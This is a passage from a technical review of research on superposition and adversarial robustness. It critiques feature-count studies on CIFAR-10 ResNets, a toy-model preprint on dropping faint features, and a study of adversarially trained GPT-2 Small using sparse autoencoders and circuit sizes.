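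To compare networks, they fitted a straight line to each network's feature count as *ε* increased and divided its slope by the count at *ε* = 0. Each step up in the number of classes (from 2 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 10) lowered this slope by 0.745, with a standard error of 0.122. Over the full range of *ε*, that is a difference of about 22% of the count at *ε* = 0 per step.

Parts of the analysis make the evidence look tidier than it is. A straight line poorly describes a rise followed by a fall. Bereska and colleagues also pooled measurements from the same networks on clean and attacked pictures. These measurements are not independent, so the standard errors may be too small. For whole-network results, they averaged across layers, giving layers with more weights more influence. The last of ResNet-18's four stages has about three quarters of its weights, so a gain in features for the whole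 network mostly reflects a gain in its deepest layers.

They report some results they can't explain. The gap between feature counts on clean and attacked images was sometimes large and sometimes negligible. Some fully connected networks had fewer features with two classes than with three, against the general trend. The convolutional networks gave significant results (*p* < 0.02), but the equivalent fully connected ones did not (*p* ≈ 0.09).

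The budgets for CIFAR-10 are unclear. The paper gives *ε* values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the analysis as a whole, but the slopes for the widest ResNets approach 80. At *ε* = 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean about 25 times as many features, far more than the fourfold increase reported for single layers. The attack used for CIFAR-10 also takes ten steps of 2/255, so it can't move further than 0.08 from its starting point. Both facts fit a budget near the usual 8/255, or 0.03.

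A bigger gap is that Bereska and colleagues report how many features the networks had but not their robust accuracy. Adversarial training can fail, especially when a very small network faces a large attack budget. A network with eight hidden neurons may not learn to separate ten classes under attack, and a network that has learned little will have few features. Some of the feature losses in the narrow networks could therefore come from failed training, and those losses wouldn't be evidence about how robust networks store features. Without the accuracies, we also can't check whether the networks that gained the most features became the most robust.

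### Whether more features mean more interference

The clearest challenge to the superposition account would be a network that became more robust while its *F*/*N* rose from below 1 to well above it. But Bereska and colleagues plot counts relative to the network trained without attacks, so their ratios show growth but don't show whether *F* exceeds *N*.

*F* can't exceed the size of the dictionary, though, which was 4*N*. So if a layer's *F* was four times as high in the robust network as in the ordinary one, the ordinary network's *F*/*N* was at most 1. It could have equaled 1 only if the robust network's SAE used all the elements of its dictionary equally, which SAEs rarely do. If the robust network's *F* was half the size of the dictionary, the ordinary network's *F*/*N* was 1/2. The deep layers of ResNet-18 that gained the most features therefore probably started with *F*/*N* below 1,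 and the paper doesn't show how many of them ended up above 1.

The limit says less about the two-class networks, since doubling only requires that *F* started at 2*N* or less. But a wide network that has to separate two kinds of digits has little reason to pack its features tightly. If its count went from 0.2*N* to 0.4*N*, it could keep every feature perpendicular before and after, and the superposition account would have nothing to explain. By Bereska and colleagues' own definition, superposition begins only when *F*/*N* exceeds 1, so an increase below that line is not an increase in superposition. (The example with fur at 70% shows that overlap is possible below the line too. A low score leaves the question open.)

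If superposition did rise in some robust networks, that would refute the claim that robust training always works by reducing superposition, which is how Elhage and colleagues' prediction is usually read. It could still be true that interference makes a network easier to attack, other things being equal, because adversarial training changes many other things. For example, a network might become much more robust by no longer relying on faint patterns, then use the freed capacity for a larger number of sturdier features that overlap a little more. It could then be more robust overall despite the added interference.

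Still, the result weakens the simplest version of the account, in which vulnerability simply increases with the amount of superposition. If that version were true, we would not generally expect adversarial training to increase *F* in any layer whose features already overlap. At the end of their section on robustness, Bereska and colleagues are also more careful than in the abstract. They write that the causal connection between superposition and robustness remains to be established, and they propose investigating it by limiting superposition through the architecture and then measuring robustness.

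Having fewer features cannot alone explain why robust networks are easier to interpret, because some robust networks gain features. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may replace meaningless shortcuts with richer features that people recognise, or that only networks short of capacity become easier to interpret. They did not measure interpretability. They suggest training one SAE jointly on an ordinary and a robust network to see whether the robust one had added variants of existing features or replaced them.

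### Why the ImageNet result can differ

Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robust ImageNet classifiers more accurately than those of standard ones, which they took to mean less superposition. Bereska and colleagues found a larger number of effective features in the deep layers of the same type of network. The two results seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in at least three ways.

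The most obvious difference between the studies is the task. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 has far less spare capacity on ImageNet. If Bereska and colleagues are right about the two regimes, ImageNet is where one would expect a robust network to lose features. The attacks also differ, since Gorton and Lewis used networks trained against L2 attacks, while the budgets and step sizes in the other study are typical of L∞ attacks.

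Finally, the measures can move in opposite directions even for the same network. Suppose two layers each have 100 dimensions and no overlap between features, so neither has any superposition. The first has 20 features, all equally active on every picture. The second has 100 features, only one of which is active on each picture. *F* is 20 for the first layer and 100 for the second. But an SAE limited to eight elements per picture misses 60% of the first layer's activity and reconstructs the second perfectly. The second layer therefore appears to have less superposition than the first when measured by SAE loss, but five times as much when measured by *F*.

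Robust training could produce this pattern. If each picture activates fewer features, and different pictures activate different ones, SAE loss falls and *F* rises. Both sets of findings would then be correct, but they would describe how networks distribute activity over pictures and reveal little about how much features overlap. Training both kinds of SAE on the same pair of networks and reporting the angles between elements that are active together would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures.

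### Seventy faint features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, an August 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Adam Elimadi, examines which features a network drops in cases where adversarial training reduces their number. Its answer, which combines the two main explanations of adversarial examples, is that adversarial training makes the network abandon non-robust features. The network then has fewer features to store, so superposition falls.

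The experiment uses the toy model with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Nobody can say in advance which features of a photograph are non-robust, so the preprint multiplies 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 and calls them robust, and multiplies the other 70 by 0.2 and calls them non-robust. It then trains one model normally and one with adversarial training, and counts a feature as dropped if the length of its direction falls below 0.01.

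The adversarially trained model dropped all 70 faint features and kept all 30 strong ones at each of the four sparsity levels. At the two highest levels, 0.88 and 0.90, the normally trained model kept all 100. This shows that the faint features were worth storing without attacks, and that the attacks made the model drop them.

The perfect match is less impressive given the attacker's budget, which was 10% of the average input length. At sparsity 0.90, a typical input has three active strong features. The published code sets a value to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity level, so active features lie between 0.9 and 1 before scaling and between 5.4 and 6 after. The average input length is therefore about 9.4, and the budget is about 0.94. At sparsity 0.78, the budget is about 1.35.

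Faint features never exceed 0.2, so at sparsity 0.90 the attacker can switch on 22 of them at full strength at once, while an ordinary input activates only about seven. The attacker therefore largely controls the model's input about the faint features, and a model that uses them will mostly output noise. The attacker can change a strong feature by at most about a sixth of its value. Keeping the faint features also does little to reduce the loss, since squared error makes a feature at 6.0 count 900 times as much as one at 0.2. Almost any reasonable learning method would drop the 70 faint features and keep the 30 strong ones.

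The construction therefore largely determines the result. According to the preprint, models can be sensitive to the ratio of the two strengths, and its features only approximate the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, which predict a label. The toy model has no labels. A better test would give the features a range of strengths, some above the budget and some below. If the cut-off moved with the budget, that would support the explanation. The experiment could also show whether a feature's overlap with others matters once its strength is taken into account.

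The preprint does claim that overlap plays a role, reporting that dropped features have more harmful interference than those the model keeps. The totals are between 0 and 2 for dropped features and near −1 for the rest. But the preprint scales all directions to the same length before calculating these totals. In the actual model, a dropped feature's direction is shorter than 0.01, so it causes almost no interference. That direction may be little more than what happened to be left when training shrank it, in which case it would have no reason to point away from the others. This might be enough to explain why its total isn't negative. Because the totals were calculated after training, they can't show that interference caused the model to drop the feature.

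The preprint also gives the wrong formula for the interference matrix. It uses *WW*ᵀ, which for this model has 20 rows, one for each hidden unit, instead of *W*ᵀ*W*, which has 100, one for each feature. The preprint reports totals for individual features, so its code probably used the right matrix, but readers can't check this because the published code covers only the data.

If the explanation is right, it counts against superposition as the main cause of vulnerability, at least in this model. The faint features are fragile because they are small compared with the attack, and they would be just as fragile even if each had its own dimension. The robust model also still has superposition, because some of its 30 features must overlap in 20 dimensions.

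The toy model also covers only one of the two regimes that Bereska and colleagues describe. It has 100 features for 20 hidden units, so it is always short of capacity, and they also found that adversarial training removes features in that regime. The preprint's causal chain can't explain why the deep layers of a wide ResNet gained features under adversarial training.

### The same question in a language model

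In September, Elimadi (2026) followed up with *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a study of the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2 Small. He continued training seven copies of the published model on the same billion tokens of text in the same order, one normally and six against attacks. The attacks shifted the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of their typical length, without changing any words.

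An attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy and by 1.64 in the normal one. Both copies were over 99% accurate at working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, a standard test in interpretability research. The robust copy was clearly worse at a second task, choosing a year later than a given one.

To guard against gradient masking, Elimadi required a one-step attack and a ten-step attack to do similar damage. This rules out models that resist only weak attacks, but masking could still weaken both attacks because they follow the gradient.

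Elimadi then trained an SAE of the same size on each copy. The SAE for the robust copy had 2.65% less reconstruction error, a small difference that was consistent across three training runs. On the task where both copies did equally well, 1,196 of the robust copy's SAE features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 for the normal copy. The robust copy looks simpler by both measures, which agrees with Gorton and Lewis's result and with what Bereska and colleagues expected for a small network with a hard task.

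Simpler features did not always mean a simpler mechanism. Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of connections in each copy that reproduces its behaviour on the task. Recovering 70% of the behaviour took 512 connections in the normal copy and 1,000 in the robust one. At 85%, both needed 1,000. At 95%, the normal copy needed 16,000 and the robust one 2,000. The robust copy would therefore be much easier to work with for a nearly complete account of what the model does, but not for a rough one.

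The result most relevant to superposition doesn't depend on an SAE. Elimadi measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls from one principal component to the next, and found that it falls faster in copies of the network trained more strongly against attacks. He presents this as confirmation that robust activations are simpler. It also supports the rival explanation of the ImageNet result, that robust networks have simpler activations whether or not their features overlap less.
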